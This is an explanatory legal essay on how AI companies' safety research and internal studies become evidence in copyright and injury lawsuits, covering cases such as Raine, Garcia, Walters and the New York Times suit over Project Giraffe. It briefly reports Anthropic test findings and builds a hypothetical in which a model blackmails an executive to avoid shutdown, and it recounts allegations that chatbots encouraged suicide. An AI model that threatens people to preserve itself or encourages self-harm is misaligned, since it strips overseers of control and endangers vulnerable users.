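OpenAI also tells the court that it used only "non-expressive aspects" of the books. Its examples are mostly linguistic rules and common facts, so a judge who read only the brief might think that models learn mainly grammar from novels. Anthropic's explanation suggests that models also learn what characters tend to do and how stories tend to go. These patterns are much closer to what readers value in fiction, and they fit the authors' complaint that OpenAI wanted books for their expressive quality.

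Still, the brief and the safety finding differ only in emphasis. In law, "non-expressive" excludes the author's particular wording and developed characters, but not every element of a story. In one of the brief's headings, Sag dismisses "vague assertions" that models "absorb" expressive value. A safety finding would make the assertion less vague, but it would not help the authors because it identifies an idea, which copyright does not protect.

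Data filtering experiments are useful to authors suing AI companies because they bear on whether a developer needed the books. An author could cite O'Brien and colleagues' work on biological threats to show that a company can drop a whole category of text and still get a general-purpose model. The experiment is limited evidence, though, because it used small models and removed text on only one subject. Leaving out every copyrighted book or web page might have a much larger effect.

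Safety research could in principle also support the argument about licences, because a developer might pay novelists for stories about decent AIs if those stories make a model behave better. But Anthropic had a model write the stories it used, which suggests that developers can get them without novelists. The usefulness of a genre is also weak evidence of the value of any one book in it.

So far these arguments are hypothetical. Neither the authors' public brief nor OpenAI's brief against them cites research on behaviour learned from training text. Redactions cover much of the authors' brief, so it could cite such research under seal. The authors have less need of it because discovery has given them OpenAI's internal messages, which concern the defendant's own models, while Anthropic's experiments concern another company's.

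Sag cites no research of this kind either, but he does cite two studies from neighbouring fields. He cites work by Cooper and colleagues on extracting books from open-weight models where he argues that courts should judge a model by its outputs "under realistic conditions". In his discussion of market harm, he cites *Outputs of Generative Diffusion Models Are Often Unattributable*, a 2026 paper by Zheng Dai and David Gifford. The paper concerns image generators, but Sag's citation means that research on tracing outputs to training data has already reached Stein's court, in a brief that agrees with the companies on most points.

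### One novel, three outputs

An invented case shows where the legal answer changes. A novelist publishes a book in which a ship's computer learns that the captain plans to switch it off, and threatens to reveal his secret. A developer buys a copy and trains a general-purpose model on it, along with billions of other texts. The model then does one of these things:

- It schemes. While managing a company's email, it learns that an executive will shut it down and threatens to expose his affair.
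- It imitates. Asked for a space adventure, it writes one with the novelist's captain, her computer and her sequence of twists, all in new words.
- It recites. Given the first line of chapter three, it produces the rest of the chapter.

| Factor | Schemes | Imitates | Recites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Favours the developer, since the output is not a story | The output entertains readers, as the novel does | The output is the novel's own text |
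| Nature of the work | Favours the novelist, but rarely matters much | Same | Same |
| Amount | Training copied the whole book, but no protected expression reaches the user | No sentences reach the user, but perhaps a protected plot and characters do | A whole chapter reaches the user |
| Market | Nobody would read the threat instead of the novel | The story might replace a sequel or the novel itself | The chapter might replace a sale if users can get it easily |

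The scheming email does not infringe copyright because it contains none of the novelist's expression. The developer therefore needs a fair use defence only for the copies it made in training, and on those facts its defence is as strong as Anthropic's was in *Bartz*.

Whether an output is lawful can depend on how closely it imitates a work. A story that shares only the blackmailing computer with a novel is lawful, but one that follows the novel scene by scene with the same characters may not be, even if no sentence matches. In October 2025 Stein refused to dismiss the authors' claim over ChatGPT's outputs because a reasonable jury could find them substantially similar to the books, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025). The outputs included book summaries and outlines for sequels, according to the Syracuse Law Review's *OpenAI Gets Denied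 Dismissal in Copyright Infringement Claim*. Stein stressed that he was taking no view on whether the outputs were fair use, as Law360's *US judge denies OpenAI bid to dismiss authors' copyright claims* (2025) reports.

The recited chapter is indisputably similar to the book, so the developer would have to argue that the extract is short, that the user made an unusual effort to get it, or that it does not replace the book.

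A bad output does not automatically make the training unfair. The Department of Justice wants courts to analyse training and outputs entirely separately. Sag agrees that they are distinct uses but finds the department's position "a little bit too categorical". He imagines a model trained only on the *Harry Potter* novels that reliably produces new stories with J. K. Rowling's characters, settings and plots. He writes that it would be artificial to treat those stories as irrelevant to why someone copied the novels.

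On Sag's view, then, one recited chapter would not defeat the training defence, but routine recitation would. OpenAI's count of about one verbatim passage per million conversations therefore helps its case. Imitation is harder for a developer to answer, because a filter that looks for matching text would miss it and counts of verbatim passages do not include it. Gogineni also said he wanted the models to imitate. Even Sag, who rejects market dilution, accepts that "indirect expressive substitution" may count as market harm in some circumstances.

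This assumes that the developer bought the book. If it took the book from a pirate library, Alsup's reasoning would make it liable in all three versions, including the one where the model only schemes. OpenAI says the passage that goes this far was not part of his ruling and is wrong, and under Chhabria's approach the download would be fair use if the training was. A company deciding whether to publish a finding about scheming therefore faces less copyright risk from what its model learned from a novel than from where the company got the novel.

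## Defences in lawsuits over harm to users

An AI company's knowledge of its model's failures matters more in an injury lawsuit than in a copyright case, because the plaintiff usually has to show that the company knew or should have known of a danger. The company's own safety research may be the best evidence of that.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

State law governs most injury suits, so the details vary. Plaintiffs usually combine negligence, meaning that the company did not take reasonable care, with strict product liability, meaning that it sold a defective product however careful it was. These questions decide most cases:

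- Was the product defective? In California, where many of the suits against OpenAI are, a design is defective if the product is less safe than ordinary users would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Part of that comparison is whether a safer design was feasible.
- Was the harm foreseeable? A company does not have to guard against events that no reasonable company would have expected.
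- Did the company have to warn people? A maker must warn of dangers that it knows about, or that the best available science would have revealed, unless they are obvious.
- Did the defect or the missing warning cause the injury? If the user would have ignored a warning, its absence made no difference.

Companies have four main defences. They argue that the user broke the terms of use, that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment, that software is a service and not a product, or that they are immune under Section 230, a 1996 federal law on content that other people provide.

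### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he started talking to the chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose bots play fictional characters, celebrities and others. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, where the founders had earlier built a chatbot model called LaMDA. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all of Garcia's claims go forward in her *Order* (2025). A judge must assume at that stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the order contains no findings about what the chatbots did to Setzer.

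The company relied mainly on the First Amendment. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* quotes the company's argument that courts have regularly dismissed claims over harmful speech, even speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that point. The company had compared its bots to characters in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway replied that it had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" express anything. The free-speech group FIRE's page on the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls her analysis "cursory".

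Conway held that the app was a product as far as Garcia's claims arose from its design rather than its content. Courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products. But Garcia also complained about design choices, alleging that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its bots imitate human habits such as stuttering.

Behaviour that a model learns in training is hard to classify as either speech or product design. The blackmail in Anthropic's tests consisted of words, which would help a defendant. But Kutasov and colleagues attribute it largely to gaps in Anthropic's safety training, and a plaintiff could call those gaps a design defect.

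Garcia used Google's caution as evidence against it. She alleged that Google had refused to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. She also alleged that Google employees had warned that people might, in the complaint's words, "ascribe too much meaning" to a chatbot's text. The complaint supports this by quoting *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a research paper published in 2021.

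One of Garcia's claims against Google was for aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, not just carelessness about warning signs. Conway held that Garcia's allegations about Google's internal reports on the dangers of chatbots, if true, could support an inference that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. Conway cited an earlier case about a bank whose own investigators had noticed unusual activity in a fraudster's accounts. She also found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because the complaint was "replete with allegations" that the defendants knew of the risks.

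The parties reported a settlement on 7 January 2026 and the court closed the case, according to the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2026) on a later dispute over lawyers' fees. No jury decided whether the app's design caused Sewell's death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning about speech. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, suggests in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like Garcia's may give other plaintiffs "false hope".

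### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide in April 2025. According to his parents' *First Amended Complaint*, he had started using ChatGPT in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork. They sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their original *Complaint* (2025) made seven claims, including strict liability and negligence claims for both defective design and failure to warn.

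The Raines allege that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from seeking help and offered to help him write a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI could have detected the crisis and intervened but did not, according to *Raine v. OpenAI*, a summary by the law firm Tyson & Mendes.

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and said the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). If anything could count as a cause, OpenAI argued, it was Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", as NBC News reported in *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. It pointed to its terms of use, which bar minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and bar anyone from using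 it for suicide or self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

OpenAI has described the same problem differently to the public. On the day the Raines sued, it published a post, *Helping people when they need it most*, saying that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". OpenAI gave the example that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that violates its safeguards.

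That example weakens OpenAI's point about the 100 referrals. A model that fails as the post describes could direct someone to help many times and still give a dangerous answer later. The referrals are relevant to causation, but the jury would also have to consider what ChatGPT wrote between them.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that 0.15 percent of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI then had about 800 million weekly users, so this was about 1.2 million people a week. It also estimated that 0.07 percent, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though the two groups may overlap.

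These estimates make it hard to call a suicidal user "unforeseeable", although they do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since any service with 800 million users will have many who are in crisis. In California, misuse generally excuses a manufacturer completely only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. Even OpenAI's terms of use weaken this defence, because a company that forbids people to use its product for self-harm has evidently considered that they might.

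OpenAI's pleading and its posts do not strictly contradict each other. Safeguards can weaken in long conversations without having caused this death, and the "and/or" in the pleading's list of kinds of misuse means that OpenAI has not committed itself to alleging all of them. The word "unforeseeable" comes closest to contradicting the posts. Someone who read only the pleading would not learn that OpenAI had expected suicidal users, trained ChatGPT to respond to them and found that the training could fail.

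OpenAI published both posts after Adam died, but the Raines need to prove what it knew or should have known before then. The August post helps them because OpenAI writes that it had learned about the weakness "over time". That doesn't establish when OpenAI found out, but it gives the family's lawyers good reason to demand the internal test results. The October post reports that a newer model gave far fewer bad answers. This suggests that a safer design was possible, though rules of evidence restrict how plaintiffs can use later improvements.

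*Raine* appears to have had no verdict by late 2026, but many similar suits have followed. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more in San Francisco on 14 October, after a dozen earlier ones. California's courts are handling many of the earlier cases in one coordinated proceeding.

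Some of the new plaintiffs emphasize design, which Conway's ruling in *Garcia* encourages. A *Complaint* (2026) filed in San Francisco in April concerns a man whose delusions ChatGPT allegedly fed. It says that "OpenAI designed GPT-4o to never say no."

OpenAI's argument about foreseeability is stronger when a user harms someone else. A woman has sued OpenAI in Florida over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. The company replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Estimates of how many users are in distress would not show that OpenAI knew this man's plans.

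### Section 230 and the question of who wrote the output

Section 230 bars treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information from another content provider, so a social network is usually not liable for a user's defamatory post. But a service is not immune for content it helped to create, because the law defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

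OpenAI argued in its answer to the Raines that Section 230 bars their claims, according to NBC News. Character Technologies seems not to have relied on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss *Garcia*, since her order does not discuss it. No American court appears to have accepted the defence for text that a chatbot composed. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Daily Journal soon after the Raines sued that Section 230 does not apply "because OpenAI is the publisher of ChatGPT output".

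The defence is difficult to combine with what AI companies argue in other cases, because they have given several accounts of where a model's output comes from:

| Dispute | Company's account of the output | Why the account helps |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (OpenAI) | The model generates new text from patterns it learned | New text is less likely to replace the books it learned from |
| Defamation (OpenAI in *Walters*) | The user drafts text with a private tool and owns the result | Defamation requires a statement to someone other than the plaintiff |
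| Injury (Character Technologies) | The output is speech that users have a right to receive | The First Amendment may bar the claim |
| Injury (OpenAI in *Raine*) | Section 230 covers it, which requires that someone else provided the content | The company is immune |

The defamation row draws on Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, which quotes OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as "a private drafting tool".

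The first and last rows conflict most directly. If ChatGPT writes something new, OpenAI is at least partly responsible for it, which should be enough to defeat a Section 230 defence.

Anthropic's account of the blackmail would not satisfy Section 230, although it sounds closer to what the law requires because it puts some of the responsibility on internet text written by other people. Even if stories taught Claude what to expect of AIs, nobody else provided the threat itself. Anthropic also chose the training text and designed the safety training, so the company would find it hard to argue that it played no part in developing the output.

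The Section 230 defence is strongest for regurgitated text, because someone else wrote it. If ChatGPT reproduced a libellous newspaper article from its training data, OpenAI could plausibly argue that the newspaper had provided the information. But OpenAI would then have to emphasize that its model reproduces training text, which it plays down in copyright cases. Section 230 also would not protect OpenAI from the newspaper's own copyright claim, because the law excludes intellectual property claims.

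The positions may be more compatible than they look. Copyright protects wording, while Section 230 covers "information". If thousands of web pages repeat a false rumour and a model restates it in its own words, the wording is new but the rumour came from others. In 2016 a federal appeals court held Google immune for a search excerpt that ran two court cases together and seemed to connect a man with a crime against a child. The user who writes the prompt is also a content provider. If a user writes most of a violent story and the model adds a sentence, much of the objectionable content came from the user. A company may also plead inconsistent defences in the alternative.

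None of this helps OpenAI much in *Raine*, because the family's complaint is about advice and encouragement that ChatGPT addressed to Adam in particular, not about text that a website had published.

### How warnings helped OpenAI in *Walters*

Admitting that its model makes mistakes helped OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from the group (Tedone, 2026, *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*). Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

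Her main reason was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the accusation as fact. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes her finding that Riehl had received "repeated disclaimers" about mistaken output and knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes made things up. ChatGPT's responses to him had also included warnings that it could not access the internet (Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI LLC*, 2025) and that it had no information from the period when the lawsuit began. Riehl worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

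Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all when it knew the model would invent things. Judge Cason rejected this because a publisher is not negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake". She reasoned that under Walters's argument, no company could operate a language model, however careful it was. OpenAI's expert had described the company's efforts to reduce errors as industry-leading, and Walters offered no expert to dispute that. He also conceded that he had suffered no actual damages.

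Early in the case, OpenAI argued in its defence that it had been "consistently open about the limitations" of the technology. The same 2023 filing accused Riehl of intentionally misusing ChatGPT. OpenAI's law firm, Gibson Dunn, later credited the win partly to how "meticulously" the company warns users about hallucination.

The ruling gives other defendants only weak support. It comes from a trial court, and Goldman thinks the case was so weak that it offers only "limited insights". A defamation claim also depends on whether a reader believed the statement, so a warning that makes the reader doubt it can defeat the claim by itself. In an injury case, someone may know that ChatGPT makes factual errors and still be harmed by its replies. A general notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes would not warn Adam Raine's parents that its safeguards could weaken over a long conversation.

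### When candour helps and when it hurts

A company's tests might show that its chatbot often starts giving dangerous advice after about 200 messages. Whether that finding helps or hurts the company in court depends largely on what the company does next.

In every long conversation, the company could show a notice that explains the problem and suggests starting a new chat. Because this would warn users at the right moment and give them a way to avoid the danger, it would be a strong defence to a claim that the company failed to warn. If a user ignored the notice, the company could also argue that its conduct did not cause the injury.

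Even with a notice, the user could still argue that the design was defective, because courts generally do not let a company rely on a warning when it could reasonably have removed the danger. A person in crisis may also be unable to follow the notice's advice, and if the user is a child, a parent may be the one who needs the warning. In *Garcia*, Conway found it sufficient that the mother alleged she would have stopped Sewell from using the app if she had known of its dangers.

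The company could instead describe the problem in a research post and leave the product unchanged. Other developers and regulators would learn about the danger, and plaintiffs would find it harder to allege that the company had hidden it. But few users read research posts, so in court the post would prove that the company knew about the danger but not that it had warned users.

The worst choice is to record the finding internally and do nothing. If the document comes out in discovery, it shows the company knew of a danger and neither fixed it nor warned anyone. In California and many other states, that can support punitive damages, which punish conscious disregard for other people's safety and can far exceed the victim's losses.

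A company could also choose not to run the test. It could still be liable, because the duty to warn covers dangers that the best available science would have revealed, and outside researchers may already have published the same result. But punitive damages and claims such as aiding and abetting usually depend on what a company actually knew. A company that expects to find more problems than it can fix therefore has a legal reason to test less, even though its users would be safer if it tested more.

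Disclosures can also become evidence that a company's advertising was false. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly alleging that it made unfounded safety claims while its products were harmful. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states cite OpenAI's own recent admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to support their concerns about agents that act against users' intentions. These are allegations, and OpenAI can reply that it disclosed the problem itself, though this would be more convincing if its advertising had been as frank as its research.

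## How research becomes evidence

Suppose an AI company wants to know how much of 10,000 copyrighted novels its new model can reproduce. An engineer tests the model, finds that it reproduces long passages from 300 of them, and recommends a filter. The company installs the filter and describes the work in a blog post. A year later, novelists sue the company. Legal rules would decide what a jury learns about the study, and OpenAI has been fighting in court over similar work of its own.

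### Commissioning the study

If the company ran the tests to improve its product, it will almost certainly have to give the novelists the engineer's report. Its lawyers could try to claim two protections, but both depend on why the company ran the tests.

Attorney-client privilege lets a client withhold from the other side confidential communications with a lawyer that were made to get or give legal advice. Copying a lawyer on the engineer's report does not make it privileged. If the lawyers ordered the tests because they needed the results to advise the company, privilege could cover what the engineer told them.

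The work-product rule protects documents that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect litigation. In New York's federal courts, it does not protect a document that the party would have written in much the same form anyway. A judge can order a party to hand over factual work product if the other side has a substantial need for it and cannot get the equivalent without undue hardship, but lawyers' opinions get much stronger protection.

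Neither protection covers the underlying facts. The novelists can still question the company under oath about whether its model reproduces their books, and their experts can run their own tests. A company has a reason to put sensitive studies under its lawyers' control, but wide circulation can forfeit the protection. It therefore has to limit who sees the results, and the engineers who train the next model may never see them.

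### Handing it over

Once the novelists sue, they can use discovery, the stage in which each side must hand over relevant documents, data and testimony. Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, they can ask for anything that is relevant, not privileged and proportional to the needs of the case, even if it would not be admissible at trial. A memorization study is plainly relevant. The company could argue that searching its training text for the novels would be too burdensome, but that argument is harder to believe if the company already filters the same text for safety.

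The company must list the documents it withholds as privileged, and the novelists can challenge the list. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who manages discovery in the New York cases against OpenAI, rejected most of OpenAI's claims of privilege over one group of Slack messages and emails because they were not legal advice, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). The messages concerned the training process, deleting pirated books and ways to get more books.

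Plaintiffs can seek employees' files even after those employees leave a company. Authors suing OpenAI asked Judge Wang to order the company to search the documents of Jack Clark and Daniela Amodei, who left in 2020 and helped to found Anthropic (Bloomberg Law's *Authors Suing OpenAI Over ChatGPT Want Anthropic Founders’ Files* (2025)). Defendants can also seek plaintiffs' research. OpenAI asked to question a consultant who worked on the New York Times's examples of copied articles, and to see the prompts used to produce them (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026)).

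### The filter and the blog post

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would limit how the novelists could use the filter as evidence. Under the rule, a party cannot use a measure the other side took after an injury, and that would have made the injury less likely, to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect or the need for a warning. Without this rule, companies might avoid fixing problems for fear of seeming to admit fault. The novelists could still use the filter for another purpose, such as showing that a filter was feasible if the company denied it. If the company itself cited the filter to show how rarely its model recites books, it would have little basis for excluding the novelists' evidence about it.

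Rule 407 gives the engineer's report much less protection, because most courts treat the repair as a "measure" but not the investigation that led to it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, read the rule more broadly in 1986 and excluded a police department's internal investigation. California's state courts have their own version of the rule, which does not exclude later repairs in strict liability cases.

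The company might next object that the report and the blog post are hearsay, meaning statements made outside the courtroom and offered to prove what they assert. Under Rule 801(d)(2), however, a party's own statements are not hearsay when its opponent offers them. This includes an employee's statements about matters within the scope of the job, so the engineer did not need permission to speak for the company.

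The company cannot use Rule 801(d)(2) to introduce its own reassuring blog posts, and would usually need a live witness instead. But if the novelists read out one damaging sentence, Rule 106 lets the company add any other part of the document that the jury should in fairness hear with it, so qualifications are worth writing down. If someone quoted Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail against it, Anthropic could insist that the jury also hear "largely" and "we hypothesize". A plaintiff suing OpenAI could not use Rule 801(d)(2) to introduce Anthropic's post, because Anthropic would not be the opposing party.

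The blog post is evidence, but the company can still tell the jury that it was mistaken, outdated or about a different model. Other statements are harder to escape:

| Statement | Effect |
|---|---|
| Blog post or research paper | Evidence that the company can dispute |
| Testimony by the company's chosen representative | Also disputable in most courts, though a reversal looks bad |
| Fact admitted in the company's formal answer to the complaint | Settles the point in that case unless the judge allows a change |
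| Response to a formal request for admission | Settles the point in that case, with the same exception |
| Position that persuaded a court | Judicial estoppel may stop the company from reversing it later |

Judicial estoppel prevents a party from winning with one position and then arguing the opposite. In *New Hampshire v. Maine* (2001), the Supreme Court considered whether the two positions were clearly inconsistent, whether a court had accepted the first, and whether the change would give the party an unfair advantage. OpenAI's 2023 letter to the Copyright Office probably does not satisfy the second factor, because the agency was collecting comments rather than deciding a case.

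If OpenAI won a copyright case by persuading Judge Stein that ChatGPT writes new text, judicial estoppel might make it hard for the company to argue in a later injury case that other people had provided the same kind of text. But New York's federal courts apply the doctrine to inconsistent factual claims, and OpenAI could reply that the two cases raise different legal questions.

### Proving what the numbers mean

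The novelists would probably need an expert to explain the study. Under Rule 702, they must show that the expert's testimony is more likely than not based on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The company's lawyers would ask about the prompts, the minimum length of a match and the control tests on books the model could not have seen. A judge might exclude an expert who counted five-word matches and used no control. Many judges have left such weaknesses for cross-examination, although a 2023 amendment to the rule was meant to make judges stricter.

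The engineer's report may face less scrutiny than the expert's own experiment, because the report is admitted as the company's statement. A jury may also find the report more convincing, since the engineer wasn't trying to win a lawsuit.

### Project Giraffe

OpenAI describes Project Giraffe as an internal effort to stop its models from inadvertently regurgitating copyrighted works. According to The New York Times and the other news plaintiffs, the project began in May 2022, before ChatGPT launched. They allege that OpenAI built tools to search its training text for their articles, remove personal details from ChatGPT conversations and run tests on those conversations. By June 2023, OpenAI had assembled 78 million of them. The public version of the plaintiffs' filing redacts most of what the tests measured and all of the results.

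The dispute is about what OpenAI told the court while it had this material. In September 2024, its lawyers said it had no tools to search the training data efficiently. Wang therefore had OpenAI set up a secure room in San Francisco where the publishers' lawyers and experts could run their own searches. In May 2025, an OpenAI engineer, Vincent Monaco, swore that the company's systems had no mechanism for searching "a large dataset of output logs" for specific content, and said that building one would be very costly.

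That month Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, including those users had asked it to delete. The publishers wanted a sample of 120 million conversations but accepted the 20 million OpenAI offered. OpenAI (2025) later objected to handing over the whole sample. It explained that it compresses old conversations for storage and must decompress them before it can search their text. It also argued that more than 99.99 percent of the sample had nothing to do with the publishers and that producing it would invade users' privacy.

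MediaPost reported that Wang thought the request proportionate, noting that OpenAI still had tens of billions of conversations. Judge Stein upheld her order in January 2026 (ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). By then OpenAI had produced the sample with 19 billion redactions, about a thousand per conversation, and Wang had called it "unusable". A more readable version arrived a week before the deadline for gathering facts.

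The publishers questioned Monaco on 27 and 28 January 2026 as OpenAI's corporate representative, a witness whom the company must prepare to testify to what it knows, not just what he knows himself. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million conversations from before it installed its filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These appear to be the 78 million and a second set of 10 million. They could help show how often ChatGPT recited articles when no filter stopped it. The sample of 20 million conversations cannot show this for the later period.

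On 7 April, Wang found that Monaco had failed to answer "even the simplest questions" and ordered another three and a half hours of testimony. She postponed a decision on sanctions but said she might impose fines or recommend treating some of his answers as admissions, according to *Judge slams key OpenAI witness in copyright infringement case for ‘hazy recollections’* (2026) in the New York Daily News, which is one of the plaintiffs.

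Monaco testified again the next day. The publishers say he admitted that OpenAI could search conversation logs and already had tens of millions with the personal details removed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the public version of his testimony is largely redacted, so outsiders cannot check the publishers' account. In May, OpenAI said the 78 million conversations had been among the training data available for the publishers to inspect since April 2025. If so, OpenAI had not withheld them completely, but it is hard to see why it spent months arguing against producing them.

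On 9 July 2026, the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI. They want OpenAI barred from relying on the 20 million sample and ordered to pay their legal costs. They also want the court to treat it as established that ChatGPT's logs contain "substantial and systematic" copying of their work, and the judge to tell the jury so. Treating the copying as established would be drastic, because OpenAI could no longer dispute it, even though its expert reported only 24 word-for-word reproductions in the sample.

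The publishers rely partly on Civil Rule 37(e) for the deleted conversations. It applies when a party should have preserved electronic data, did not take reasonable steps to do so and cannot restore or replace what it lost. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge can do no more than is necessary to cure the harm. The judge can presume that the data was unfavourable to the party that lost it, or tell the jury that it may or must do so, only if that party intended to deprive its opponent of the data. The publishers argue that OpenAI's statements about its search tools, made while it was deleting conversations, prove that intent. They also invoke Rule 37(b), which allows a judge to punish a party for disobeying a court order without finding such intent.

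OpenAI denied the allegations in August and accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and seeking an "end run around proving their case" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). It said it had spent millions of dollars on one of the largest document productions in American litigation. It also called its conduct routine (Mealey’s, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). Microsoft, which the publishers do not accuse of destroying anything, warned that sanctions against OpenAI could prejudice the jury against Microsoft too (MLex, *Microsoft says sanctioning OpenAI in US copyright suit would spur 'spillover prejudice'*, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

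Some of OpenAI's statements may differ from the testimony only in scope. A company can be able to search 78 million conversations it has already extracted but not tens of billions of compressed ones. Monaco's sworn statement is the hardest to explain this way, because 78 million conversations would ordinarily count as a large dataset. Whether the accounts conflict depends on what the Giraffe tools could look for, which is redacted.

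Giraffe also shows how a lawsuit can change the status of continuing research. The publishers asked for the tests that OpenAI ran after they sued, or at least a list of any it was withholding as privileged. Wang refused but left the publishers free to ask again. OpenAI's existing list of privileged documents includes an item the company prepared "at the direction of" its outside lawyers.

### The deleted LibGen datasets

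The authors' privilege dispute with OpenAI concerns its reasons for deleting pirated books. Stein (2026) recounts in *Opinion & Order* that an OpenAI employee downloaded books from Library Genesis (LibGen) in 2018. OpenAI made two datasets from them, Books1 and Books2, used these to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and deleted them in mid-2022. It later recovered versions of both, which the authors say are incomplete. In *Class Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to OpenAI’s Objection* (2025), the authors allege that OpenAI "deleted the evidence".

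OpenAI's lawyers first told the authors, in March 2024, that the company had deleted the datasets "due to their non-use". In January 2025, an OpenAI lawyer testified that legal counsel had been involved in the decision, and the company began to claim privilege over the reasons. That June, it tried to replace its earlier letters with versions that did not mention non-use. By July, it said it did not believe there were any non-privileged reasons.

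In November 2025, Wang ruled that OpenAI had lost its privilege over its 2022 communications about the deletion. She held that OpenAI had revealed one of its supposedly privileged reasons, had kept changing its position, and had put its good faith in issue by denying wilful infringement. As Loeb & Loeb summarize her reasoning, a company that puts its good faith in issue cannot then use privilege to block questions about what it believed. Wang had read some of the messages and called them "likely probative of willfulness", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit (2)* (2025). She also ordered OpenAI's in-house lawyers to testify, as the law firm Sterne Kessler notes.

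Stein remarked at a January hearing that OpenAI's shifting position was "not a good look" (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge (1)* (2026)). But on 6 February he set Wang's ruling aside. He reasoned that "non-use" was a fact, not legal advice, so mentioning it disclosed nothing privileged. He found that OpenAI had always claimed privilege over its lawyers' advice, though it had sometimes worded the claim badly and had improperly told its witness not to answer a question about unprivileged facts. Both judges also rejected the authors' argument that the messages fell under an exception for communications that further a crime or fraud.

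Stein's third point matters most for internal research. A company that only denies infringing wilfully doesn't put its beliefs in issue, and the authors must still prove wilfulness. If it offers evidence that its employees thought they were acting lawfully, it puts those beliefs in issue and loses its privilege over the relevant legal advice. OpenAI avoided this by promising not to present a good-faith defence. It can still argue from other facts that it did not infringe wilfully, but its employees cannot tell the jury that they believed the copying was legal.

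The company in the invented study would face the same choice. Its engineer's report proves that the model had memorized 300 novels, but employees could know that and still sincerely believe that training on them was fair use. To let employees say so, the company would probably have to reveal its lawyers' advice. If it kept that advice private, the jury would see the report without the company's best explanation.

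### What one document can cost

US copyright owners can choose statutory damages, which don't require proof of how much they lost. The usual range is $750 to $30,000 for each work, and the ceiling rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For the 10,000 novels, the two ceilings are:

10,000 × $30,000 = $300 million

10,000 × $150,000 = $1.5 billion

The difference is $1.2 billion. If the engineer's report raises the chance of a wilfulness finding by one percentage point, the company's expected cost rises by up to $12 million (0.01 × $1.2 billion), which is probably far more than the study cost.

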